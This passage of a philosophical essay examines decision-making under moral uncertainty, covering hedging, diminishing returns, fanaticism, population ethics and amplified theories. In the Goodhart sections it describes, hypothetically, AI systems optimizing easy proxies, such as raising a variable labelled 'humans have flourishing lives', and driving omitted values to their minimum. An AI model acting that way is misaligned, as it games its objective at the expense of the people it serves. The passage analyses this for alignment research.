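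A further assumption is that a half chance of 100 turns is as good as 50 turns for certain. This is false for many things that people value. Armstrong observes that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not simply as good as one with both. Someone with such values would prefer sharing, even before knowing the credences. The risk is also greater when the same credences govern many decisions, because an agent that stays at 50.1% will favor the same hypothesis every time.

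I find the before-the-fact argument convincing for values that really are linear in resources, provided that neither hypothesis starts at a disadvantage.

 For other values, it gives no reason to accept winner-take-all.

### Diminishing returns

The steward will divide the units if each extra unit in a kind of project adds less than the one before. Suppose x units in the right kind of project are worth √x points instead of x. An extra unit in kind i then adds about ci/(2√xi) to expected value, where ci is the credence in Hi and xi is the number of units already there. At the best division, this gain is the same for every kind, since otherwise moving a unit from one kind to another would raise expected value. The allocations are therefore proportional to the squares of the credences, which gives about 46, 36 and 18 units.

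With logarithmic returns, an extra unit adds ci/xi, and the best division is exactly 40, 35 and 25. This is the proportional split that seemed right for Jane, the donor torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens. The expected-value rule recommends it only when returns are logarithmic.

Nearly linear returns give very little protection. If x units are worth x^0.9 points, the allocations are proportional to the tenth power of the credences, so the steward gives about 78.6 units to kind 1, 20.7 to kind 2 and 0.7 to kind 3.

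High powers of this kind also appear in language models. Developers usually penalize a model for drifting from its original behavior, which preserves some variety. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that this penalty still leaves a strong bias towards the majority. If the original model was equally likely to give either of two responses, the trained model gives each with a probability proportional to the share of people who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, if 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other, the model gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time.

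Their remedy is a separate reward for variety, which shrinks the benefit of making a response more probable as its probability rises. At the right strength, this makes the model's responses match the shares of people exactly, apart from any bias in the original model. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with a weaker reward for variety, because quality fell at high settings. Some disagreement between raters is also noise, which there is no reason to reproduce. Xiao and colleagues arrived at a similar reward by a different route, and it reduced the mismatch between the model's responses and the reward model's preferences by 29% in one language model and 41% in another.

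Armstrong shows that even mild diminishing returns change the robot's behavior. Suppose that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) points, and that the robot cares somewhat less about later turns. Then it will return to both squares infinitely often, as long as it has some credence in each hypothesis. But with 1% credence in the right-hand hypothesis, the robot would not go right until it had spent more than 10^42 turns on the left.

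Diminishing returns favour splitting resources only if returns fall noticeably over the range that the agent controls. Suppose that returns follow a square root, but other people have already put 10,000 units into each kind of project. The steward's 100 units will barely change the return on each further unit, so they should all go to kind 1. A small donor may therefore have good reason to back a single cause even if the world as a whole should fund several.

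### Gains from trade

A compromise can win without diminishing returns if one option scores well under several hypotheses. Armstrong gives the robot an extra square where each turn is worth 0.7 points under the left-hand hypothesis and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected value is about 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 for the left-hand square, so the robot goes there and stays. But if the extra square is worth 1.5 points under the left-hand hypothesis and −0.1 under the other, its expected value is about 0.70. The robot still goes there, even though under the right-hand hypothesis this is now worse than doing nothing.

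We can compare such cases by plotting each plan's value under one hypothesis against its value under another. A plan is on the Pareto frontier if no other plan does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other. If the frontier bulges outwards, the expected-value rule tends to choose a plan in the middle, and a small change in credence moves the choice only slightly. If it is straight, the choice jumps to one end. If it curves inwards, the rule won't choose a plan in the dent, whatever the credences are.

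For the steward, a compromise project worth the same amount under all three hypotheses wins only if its value per unit is higher than the largest credence. A compromise worth 0.39 per unit would get nothing, even though it would be worth far more than kind 1 under both H2 and H3. Since the largest of three credences is always at least a third, the steward would never choose a compromise worth less than a third per unit.

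In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses a similar case, an AI that thinks it equally likely that only paperclips or only staples have value. It might look for a "stapleclip" that serves as both. If a stapleclip counts in full under each hypothesis, it is worth making as long as it takes less than twice the material of a paperclip or a staple. Otherwise the AI will make only paperclips or only staples.

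Demski argues generally that a credence sets the rate at which the agent trades one hypothesis's value against another's, but does not guarantee any hypothesis a share of the resources. He argues that the true hypothesis needs a credence above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. We can check this by scaling each hypothesis's values from 0 to 1. If the true hypothesis has credence c, the agent can get an expected value of at least c by satisfying it completely. The other hypotheses can contribute at most 1 − c, so the chosen action must score at least (2c − 1)/c on the true one. This guarantees a third of the best possible score at 60% credence, and nothing at 50% or less.

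This is a worst case. Armstrong replied that it applies only if the true hypothesis is roughly linear in resources. If the value it assigns falls steeply when something vital runs out, the agent has much more reason to avoid sacrificing it. Demski also expects hypotheses with substantial credence to agree about a lot, since they all have to fit the same evidence.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments that give some idea of how often averaging goes wrong. They generated many small artificial worlds, drew two random reward functions for each, treated one as the true reward, and optimized mixtures of the two. An agent with 70% credence in the true reward would maximize a mixture that gives that reward 70% of the weight. In 19.3% of the experiments, increasing the optimization pressure first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Early on, the agent can often improve its score on both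 functions. Once it reaches the surface of the solid of possible policies, it has to move along that surface, sometimes towards a corner that is worse on the true reward. This mechanism is general, but human values are not random reward functions, so we can learn little about real AI systems from the 19.3% figure.

### What a larger menu does

A new option can lead an agent to abandon a compromise. Suppose the steward has the compromise project back and then discovers a new kind-2 project worth 3 points per unit under H2 and nothing under H1 or H3. Putting everything into the new project has an expected value of 0.35 × 300 = 105, compared with 70 for the compromise. The steward's credences have not changed, but the steward now acts as if certain of H2, although H2 is not the most probable hypothesis.

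A project that only H2 favors must be worth more than 2 points per unit to beat the compromise, and one that only H3 favors must be worth more than 2.8. A hypothesis with 1% credence would need a project worth more than 70 points per unit, so it can determine the agent's choice only when its stakes are very high.

Whether a search through many options turns up such projects depends on how the options' values are distributed. Suppose the steward examines a million projects, and the values under each hypothesis follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve), independently of the other hypotheses. Very extreme values are then much rarer than moderately high ones. About one project in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above the mean under a given hypothesis, but about one in 1,900 is more than two above the mean under both of two hypotheses. The project with the highest expected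 value will therefore tend to be good under all three hypotheses. On average, it will be about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean under H1, 2.9 under H2 and 2.1 under H3.

The result is very different when values are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormously larger than the rest. Suppose that a project's value exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1. One project in 10,000 is then worth more than 100 points under a given hypothesis, but only one in 6.25 million is worth more than 50 under both of two hypotheses. Among a million projects, the one with the highest expected value will typically be worth over a thousand points under one hypothesis and about 2, the average, under each of the others. A wider search therefore makes the steward's choice more extreme. The hypothesis that favors the chosen project will be H1 about 46% of the time, H2 about 36% and H3 about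 18%, so more often than not the choice will suit a hypothesis other than the most probable one.

Both calculations assume that the hypotheses' values are independent. Good compromises are easier to find when the hypotheses agree about many options, and harder when options that are good under one tend to be bad under another. The calculations also assume that the values are accurate. Errors in estimating them would create a separate bias.

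Armstrong adds that some hypotheses are easier to satisfy than others. If kind-3 projects were worth 2 points per unit under H3, they would have an expected value of 0.50 per unit, and the steward would spend everything on them, even though H3 is the least probable hypothesis. An AI might find it much easier to increase a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" than to help humans flourish. The more hypotheses the AI considers, the more likely that some will be both easy to satisfy and not too improbable, and its effort will go to those.

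Diminishing returns do not fully solve this problem. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong models an agent that divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables. The agent knows five variables that humans care about. It also knows that 100 of the others matter to humans, but not which 100. Every variable has diminishing returns, and some are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much of the budget as the others to reach the same level. If the agent maximizes the expected average of the variables that humans care about, it leaves the stiff ones barely above zero, although each is as likely to matter as any other uncertain variable.

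Armstrong then changes the objective to the expected minimum of the variables that humans care about, so that a high level of one cannot make up for the lack of another. With about 40 stiff variables, humans almost certainly care about at least one of them, and the agent raises all the variables together. It still maximizes expected value, but under every hypothesis, a good outcome now requires all the things humans care about.

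### When every hypothesis leaves something out

Armstrong's agent has a complete list of what might matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the list is incomplete. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the human but uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

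They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so the state would not have been the best one for that objective.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and value the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The best result is a level of 5 for each, which gives a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no level can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of them and nothing for diversity or well-being, a total of about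 14.1. In their simulations, the true total rose at first and then fell, whichever two attributes the objective included.

A mean objective includes an attribute if any hypothesis with nonzero credence does. Giving a little credence to such a hypothesis may help, depending on the trade-offs. In the recommendation example, an attribute with a hundredth of the weight of the others would end up at a hundredth of their level, but with the steward's linear trade-offs it would get nothing.

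In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a later defense of averaging, Armstrong accepts that averaging cannot make up for missing variables. If all of an AI's hypotheses are about world GDP and human survival, no weighting of them will make the AI care about happiness. Including a variable in the wrong role can be nearly as bad. If something is necessary for a good outcome but the hypotheses treat it as one good among many, the AI may trade it away completely.

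Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the harm has no limit. They assume that, for any level of value we choose, changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Under this assumption, which they call compactness, an incomplete objective can bring the human's utility below any chosen level if some attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough.

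In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. He describes a world whose value is the sum of happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. An optimizer that cares only about happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world began with 3 units of each but a small gain if it began with 2 of each, although the compactness condition holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and incomplete objectives can do harm even with such a limit.

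Neth proposes two simpler conditions. First, if every best possible state has some of at least one attribute that the objective omits, then maximizing this incomplete objective will not lead to a best state. Second, if the world now has some of an omitted attribute, and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one, then maximizing the incomplete objective will eventually leave things worse than they are now. These conditions describe the danger better because they compare the final state with the best one and with the present, and do not require that things could become arbitrarily bad. Like the original theorem, they do not establish how soon the harm would come.

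Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the missing attributes fixed while the robot works, and having the human regularly revise which attributes the objective mentions. Together, these measures lead to the best possible state under further assumptions about the utility function and the resource limits. Neth objects that people would then have to track every attribute and know how much each one matters, when they usually use an incomplete objective because they cannot do this.

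## How a theory with low credence and high stakes takes over the decision

The steward would give everything to kind 3 if its projects were worth 2 points per unit under H3, the least probable hypothesis. Slightly less would be enough. If we multiply all of H3's values by s, and there is no compromise project, kind 3 has the highest expected value when 0.25 × s is above 0.40, which means s is above 1.6.

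The compromise project offers some protection, because multiplying H3's values by s also makes the compromise worth more under H3. Its expected value is 0.525 + 0.175 × s per unit, so kind 3 overtakes it only when s is above 7. But if H3 ranks a compromise below kind 3, kind 3 will overtake it once s is large enough.

### The condition for domination

We can state the condition for any pair of actions. Suppose that hypothesis H has credence c, and that action a is better than action b by D points under H. Each rival hypothesis Hj has credence cj, and under it b is better than a by dj points. Then a has the higher expected value exactly when

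c × D > Σj cj × dj

H determines the choice if its credence times its stakes is greater than the sum of the same products for its rivals. If H has credence c and stakes D, and its rivals all have stakes d, the condition becomes D/d > (1 − c)/c. A hypothesis with 10% credence needs stakes more than 9 times as large as its rivals', one with 1% credence needs more than 99 times, and one with a credence of one in a million needs about a million times. If stakes have no upper limit, a hypothesis with any credence above zero can determine the choice.

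Fanatical domination occurs when a hypothesis with very low credence determines the decision. Baker gives the example of an agent who is almost sure of a moderate theory but has a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

| | Moderate theory (0.99999) | Fanatical theory (0.00001) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Second action | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

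The agent is almost certain that the first action is better, yet under the expected-value rule she must take the second. She acts as if she were certain of a theory she thinks is almost certainly false. The fanatical theory would determine her choice at any stakes above 499,995 points.

The agent who tells the truth because of her one-third credence in Kantian ethics makes the same calculation. Anyone who approves of her choice but rejects the choice here needs a reason to treat very low credences differently from moderate ones.

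A theory can also have no influence on the decision even when the agent has very high credence in it. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, describe an agent who has 99.9% credence in a theory on which every option is equally good, and splits the rest equally between two theories that do rank the options. The first theory adds the same amount to every option's expected value, so she chooses as if she had a credence of one half in each of the other two.

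### Population ethics

Greaves and Ord ask whether domination happens among theories that philosophers defend in population axiology, which ranks states of the world that may contain different people or different numbers of people. They argue that an agent with any credence in the Total View will choose as that view recommends once the numbers are large enough, even if most of her credence is in theories that recommend the opposite.

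The table gives the main theories. Its last column shows what happens when one person with a modestly good life joins a very large population whose members are happier on average.

| View | Value of a population | Effect of the extra person |
|---|---|---|
| Total View | Average welfare × number of people | A gain equal to that person's welfare |
| Average View | Average welfare | A loss close to zero |
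| Variable value views | Average welfare, or a function of it, × a function of population size that levels off | Close to zero |
| Presentism | Total welfare of people who already exist | None |
| Necessitarianism | Total welfare of people who will exist whatever the agent does | None |

Suppose there are N people with an average welfare of 50, and a new person would have a welfare of 10. Under the Total View, adding this person is a gain of 10, however large N is. Under the Average View, it is a loss of 40/(N + 1). An agent with 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in the Average View, who treats a point on one scale as equal to a point on the other, should add the person if N is at least 396. If she makes each point of average welfare count a million times as much, the threshold rises to about 396 million people. There is such a threshold for any exchange rate between the two scales that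 doesn't depend on the size of the population.

An agent who divides her credence between the Total View and the Average View is more likely to side with the Average View in a small population, and she always sides with the Total View in a sufficiently large one. This reverses the common intuition that adding someone with below-average welfare is good when the population is small and bad when it is large. Philosophers devised variable value views partly to capture that intuition.

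In their next scenario, an action would slightly improve the lives of everyone alive today but carry a small risk of ending humanity. Under the Total View, the expected loss is the probability of extinction times the welfare of everyone who would otherwise have lived, so it grows in proportion to the size of the future population. Presentism favors the action by the amount that living people gain, which stays the same however many future people there are. Any other rival theory that favors the action also does so by a limited amount.

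Space settlement has the same structure, with a cost to people alive at the time and an arbitrarily large number of future settlers. In both scenarios, the Total View's stakes grow without limit while those of rival views stay bounded. When a single person is added, the Total View's stakes instead stay fixed and those of rival views shrink towards zero. In all three cases, the ratio of the Total View's stakes to its rivals' has no upper limit. Increasing the population always helps the option the Total View favors, so once that option has the higher expected value, this remains true at any larger population.

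A theory could resist domination if its stakes also grew without limit in the opposite direction. The "Reverse Total View" would do this, because it assigns each population the negative of its value under the Total View, but nobody believes it. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory meets this condition, apart from some close relatives of the Total View.

### Are real populations large enough?

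A result about ever-larger populations might never matter in practice, so Greaves and Ord try some realistic numbers. They compare the Total View with a person-affecting theory that gives no weight to future people whose existence depends on the decision. They assume that the two theories agree about the value of benefiting someone who already exists, and they use this agreement to put both theories on a shared scale.

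For extinction, they suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, each living 100 years. The present generation can reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so 70 trillion future lives are at stake, and the reduction in risk saves 700 million of them in expectation. If the present generation also numbers seven billion, its sacrifice is equivalent to the welfare of 7 million lives.

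Under the person-affecting theory, only the sacrifice counts, so the plan is worse by 7 million lives. Under the Total View, both count, and the plan is better by 693 million lives, or 99 times as much. The agent should therefore make the sacrifice if her credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting theory. This result depends on how long humanity is expected to last. If that were 100,000 years, the ratio would fall to 9, and if it were 10,000 years, the plan would be neither better nor worse even under the Total View.

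The difference in stakes is much larger for space settlement. Suppose that people settle 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in the galaxy. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To start this, people on Earth accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. If the unit is one century of life on Earth, the settlements are worth 100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 10 million units, and the loss on Earth is 0.1 units. The Total View's stakes are about 100 million times as large as the person-affecting theory's, so a relative credence of about one in 100 million is enough for settlement to have the higher expected value.

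Greaves and Ord call these numbers speculative but point out that much less favorable ones would lead to the same choice. With only ten settlements that each lasted 1,000 years, the ratio would still be 49, and a relative credence of about 2% would be enough. The shared scale matters more. If the agent rescales the theories to give them equal influence, domination becomes harder, and whether it would occur in practice depends on the details of the method.

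### Critical levels and the repugnant conclusion

Critical-level views can also take over the decision, as the Total View does. On these views, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's welfare is above some level α. The value of a population is (average welfare − α) × number of people, and the Total View is the special case in which α is zero. Because the stakes on critical-level views also grow in proportion to the population, other theories cannot outweigh them either.

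In another case of a mean objective, an agent with 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with critical level α gives every option the same expected value as she would if she had 50% credence in a single view with critical level α/5.

The combined view can count a larger population as worse. If the critical-level view's α is 50, the combined critical level is 10. Suppose settlers on other planets would each have a welfare of 8. The agent has four times as much credence in the Total View, on which each settler is a gain, as in the critical-level view. But each settler lowers the expected value by one point, since 0.4 × 8 − 0.1 × 42 = −1. With enough settlers, a view with 10% credence would outweigh all the others, including the Total View. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to suppose that future people would be above the combined level, in which case the agent would still avoid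 extinction and settle space.

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that the Total View implies that, for any population, however large and happy, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. An agent who follows the expected-value rule can reach nearly the same conclusion without believing the Total View. For any population, however large and happy, she will rank some vast population above it whose members have welfare barely above her combined critical level. Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion. It hardly differs from Parfit's conclusion if the combined level is close to zero.

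They offer one reason to find it less repugnant than the original, though they expect many people to remain unconvinced. Under most theories on which the happier population is better, it is better by a fairly modest amount, whereas under the Total View the larger population can be better by any amount. Someone who thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is false might therefore still accept that the stakes justify acting on it.

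Greaves and Ord accept that the result may count against the expected-value rule as a fully general principle, and compare it to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment Pascal's Mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite benefit you name in return. If you give the promise any credence, you can name a benefit large enough that handing over the wallet maximizes expected value. Most people think handing it over would be absurd, but they still insure their homes even though the chance of ever making a claim is small. Greaves and Ord conclude that we should look for a modest change to the rule that affects only extreme cases.

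Greaves and Ord think the extinction and settlement cases are more like insurance. Every theory of population ethics has some implausible implications, so an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View or one of its relatives. These views also recommend nothing repugnant in the two cases. By contrast, we should have far less than one in a million credence in a theory on which it is extremely good to set cats on fire for fun, and no such theory should decide what anyone does. Greaves and Ord nevertheless think it reasonable to reject the expected-value rule because of the extinction and settlement results alone.

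The comparison with insurance depends on the agent's credence as well as on the decision. If an agent's credence in the Total View were only one in a million, the view would still outweigh the opposing side in the settlement case by about 100 to 1, but the case would look much more like the mugging.

### Amplified theories

Some theories have high stakes only because of their scale. If all moral theories measure value on a universal scale, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord believe, then every theory has counterparts that agree with it about every choice but multiply all its values by, for example, a thousand or a billion. Philosophers call these counterparts amplifications of the original theory.

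A tiny credence in an amplification can reverse a decision. In the example of the lie, telling the truth leads by 36 points. Suppose the agent moves one millionth of her total credence from utilitarianism to a version of it with a billion times the stakes. This adds 1,000 points in favor of lying, so she lies, even though she has not changed her mind about what Kantian ethics or utilitarianism recommends or how likely each is to be right.

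Greaves and Ord reply that an agent can avoid the problem by having very low credence in such "hysterical" theories, which seems reasonable anyway. But the credence must fall faster than the stakes rise. If the agent's credence halves with each tenfold increase in stakes, each amplification contributes five times as much to the expected value as the last. If the credence falls to a tenth each time, every amplification contributes the same amount, and the total is still infinite because there are infinitely many of them.

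It is also unclear what would justify such a steep decline. Baker points out that we usually judge moral theories by their verdicts and explanations, and by virtues such as simplicity. A theory and its amplifications do equally well by all these standards, so we have only raw intuition to separate them. The mugger's story is different because there is a much better explanation of his behavior, which is that he is lying.

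Amplification has no effect if it applies equally to every theory. Suppose the agent spreads her credence over amplifications of Kantian ethics in the same proportions as over amplifications of utilitarianism. If the average multiplier is finite, it increases both theories' stakes by the same factor, and her choices stay the same. Spreading credence this way seems natural for someone with no evidence about which theories have the higher scale. It does not stop theories with infinite stakes from taking over the decision, or the Total View, whose high stakes come from the number of people it counts.

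### Infinite stakes

An absolutist theory on which no benefit could justify a murder can be represented by giving murder a value of minus infinity. Any positive credence times minus infinity is minus infinity, so the absolutist theory determines the decision over any theories with finite stakes, however improbable the agent thinks the absolutist theory is.

The rule gives no answer when the stakes are infinite on both sides. For almost any action, an agent may have some credence in a theory on which the action is infinitely good and some in a theory on which it is infinitely bad. The expected value is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. MacAskill and his co-authors accept that this problem would break their theory unless someone can solve it.

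One repair is to choose the action whose probability of an infinitely good result most exceeds its probability of an infinitely bad one. Baker objects that this makes finite values irrelevant whenever infinite ones are possible. Suppose one option offers a tiny chance of infinite value, an even tinier chance of infinite disvalue, and otherwise an enormous amount of suffering. Another guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of good. The repaired rule requires the agent to choose the first option, even though it will almost certainly lead to enormous suffering.

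Eddy Chen and Daniel Rubio propose using surreal numbers, a number system in which infinite quantities behave more like ordinary ones. In this system, the infinite number ω satisfies ω − ω = 0, so opposing infinite stakes can cancel and the expected value is defined. But a millionth of ω is still larger than any finite number. As Baker observes, the proposal ends the paralysis but still lets a theory with infinite stakes and very low credence dominate the decision.

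### Ruling out theories known to be false

Some philosophers hold that when we make decisions, we should ignore any possibility we know to be false, even if we give it some small credence. On this view, you can keep your wallet because you know the mugger has no secret powers. The same policy would protect an agent from fanatical moral theories if she knew they were all false.

Baker argues that she does not know this. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended absolute prohibitions, and it would be overconfident to claim to know that they were wrong. Longtermism holds that many present choices have extremely high stakes because they affect vast numbers of future people, and we don't know that it is false either. If only intuition counts against a theory's amplifications, it is hard to see how anyone could know that they are all false.

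His other argument applies a principle about knowledge from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Suppose you glance around a hall that contains exactly 50 people and judge that there are at least 50. You are right, but you could easily have made the same judgment if there had been 49, so you do not know it. Now suppose an amplification counts as fanatical if it multiplies a theory's values by k or more. You cannot distinguish a multiplier of k from one very slightly smaller. If you reject the amplification by k as fanatical, you could easily have rejected the slightly smaller one for the same reason and been wrong, so you do not know that the amplification by k is fanatical.

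The multiplier argument covers only theories close to the boundary. Someone might still know that a theory with a billion times the stakes is false, just as you could know at a glance that a hall with 50 people contains more than five. But theories at the boundary are by definition extreme enough to dominate the decision, so ruling out only the wildest theories would not prevent this. Baker's examples of absolutism and longtermism are more persuasive, because thoughtful people believe both.

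### Tiny probabilities in general

MacAskill and his co-authors reply that fanaticism also arises without moral uncertainty, because expected value theory has trouble with tiny probabilities of enormous gains. They expect the same solution to work in both cases.

The most direct solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections. Any particular threshold seems arbitrary. As with My Favourite Theory, the result can depend on how one counts theories, since an agent could divide a theory with 1% credence into enough variants that each falls below the threshold. Small risks can also add up. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk of disaster a million times has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

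The last objection is weaker for moral theories, because risks add up in this way only if they are independent. A theory that is true in one decision is true in all of them. If an agent ignores a theory with a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and does so in a million decisions, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong every time and otherwise makes no mistake. But a threshold low enough to be plausible would not exclude the Total View, and for most people it would probably not exclude absolutism either.

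Other solutions cap utility or give extra weight to bad outcomes. Baker argues that the extra weight is not enough, because high enough stakes can still overcome any weight above zero.

Any rule that avoids fanaticism also faces a more general puzzle. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept this and every later offer, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years and less than one chance in 10^21 of getting them.

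There are only three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness:** give up any sure benefit, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- **Timidity:** at some point, refuse to accept a slightly lower probability in return for any increase in the prize, however great.
- **Non-transitivity:** deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

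If you are never timid, you can always find another exchange that improves your ticket, and a finite number of exchanges will make its probability of winning as low as you like. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so you are reckless.

Timidity is hard to defend when the benefits go to different people, since saving a third person does not seem less important just because you have already saved two others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if the utility of saving lives has an upper limit, then for some number n it is better to save n lives with probability p than to save any finite number with a probability 1% smaller. Beckstead and Thomas add that timid views can make the best choice depend on events far away in space and time that nobody can affect, and that these views still recommend some strange long shots.

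*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save a life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value theory favors the research if the value of happy lives simply adds up, and Wilkinson defends this verdict without assuming expected value theory.

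According to Wilkinson, people who reject fanaticism must turn down trades that seem clearly good, like some of those the devil offers. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let minute differences in probability make an absurdly large difference. Their choices may depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, because if the value of the world levels off as it contains more happy lives, the value of another life depends on how many happy lives there have already been. And in some cases they cannot rank two options the way they know they would if they learned more.

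Wilkinson responds to the objection that fanaticism is counterintuitive by citing evidence that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the appeal to intuition but do not remove it, because the research in the donor's case still does not look much better when we think carefully about the probabilities.

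An argument from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems stronger to many philosophers because it appeals to the interests of individuals. Suppose you can either give a benefit of 1 to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a benefit of 1.1. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would get more from the gamble, so the gamble gives everyone better prospects, even though it will almost certainly help nobody. The argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism, since someone who cares about average welfare could accept it without being willing to take every long shot.

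Fanaticism also has serious problems. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2 points if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one point to the game's expected value, which is therefore infinite. A player who maximizes expected points would trade any prize she wins for a new game, even if she had to give up extra points to do so. Agents with such preferences sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than another series available to them, and they sometimes accept a loss to avoid information. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar problems arise for reckless views in general, and that these views rank any chance of an infinite benefit above every guaranteed finite one.

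Someone who accepts fanaticism about moral theories would also have to live very differently. Baker suggests that they should make it a top priority to study high-stakes theories, which would lead them from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism, and then live by whichever theory with infinite stakes came out ahead. This position is consistent, but it gives up most of the reasons people had for hedging.

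Other philosophers defend moderate views, between fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some objections to moderate views affect only the less plausible versions, and that the others are problems for fanatics too. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thorough forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. Since every position has serious problems, an agent has good reason to be uncertain about fanaticism as well.

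### Uncertainty about fanaticism itself

Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent handles uncertainty about values by maximizing expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory will make her reckless. Under a theory with bounded values, a long shot can be worse than the alternative by only a limited amount, but under a reckless theory, a large enough prize can make it better by any amount. A large enough prize can therefore always make up for the agent's low credence in the reckless theory.

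Baker finds the same pattern when an agent is unsure which decision rule is correct. In the table with the moderate and fanatical theories, the expected-value rule favors the second action by 15 to 10. A rule that caps utility at 100 favors the first action by 9.97 to 5. If we raise the fanatical theory's stakes, the second action's lead under the expected-value rule grows without limit, while the other rule's numbers hardly change. Weighing the two rules by their stakes would therefore let the fanatical theory dominate again. There is no settled way to weigh decision rules against each other, and Baker notes that a defender of the cap could say people should follow the correct rule, whatever they believe about it.

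The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, makes the argument without assuming that the agent maximizes expected value across theories. Suppose you think it equally likely that value has an upper limit and that it does not, and you can choose one of three deals:

- **A:** 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- **B:** 10 billion units of value if value is unbounded.
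- **C:** a one-in-a-googol (10^100) chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

Suppose deal A offers an even chance of a substantial benefit. Deal B offers the same chance of a far larger benefit, but pays only if fanaticism is true, meaning that value is unbounded and people should maximize its expectation. Deal C offers an almost nonexistent chance of an infinite benefit, and also pays only if fanaticism is true. B seems better than A. C is better than B if fanaticism is true, and neither pays anything otherwise. By transitivity, C is better than A, so an agent should give up the even chance for the almost nonexistent one. Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to views that ignore small probabilities, and to agents who give fanaticism only a one-in-10-billion chance of being true.

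A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objected that the argument treats value as something we can count in units that mean the same thing under every theory. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument doesn't need a common unit, only some benefit under the unbounded view that clearly matters more than a given benefit under the bounded view.

This reply seems right, and it shows which step an opponent has to reject. Preferring C to B requires little more than respect for unanimity, since one theory ranks C higher and the other ranks them equally. Preferring B to A requires a comparison between theories. That comparison is plausible when the credences are equal, but the argument needs a similar one for every credence above zero. An agent can deny that it holds for every credence by limiting how much any one theory can influence the decision, as some methods of rescaling and bargaining do. She then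 has to accept that beyond some point, raising the stakes under an improbable theory makes no difference to what she should do.

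## The optimizer's curse when the errors lie in the values

Any rule that multiplies credences by stakes requires numbers for both. So far we have assumed that the agent has the right numbers, but a real agent has to estimate them. If it then chooses the option with the highest estimated value, it will tend to choose one whose value it has overestimated, even if its estimates are unbiased.

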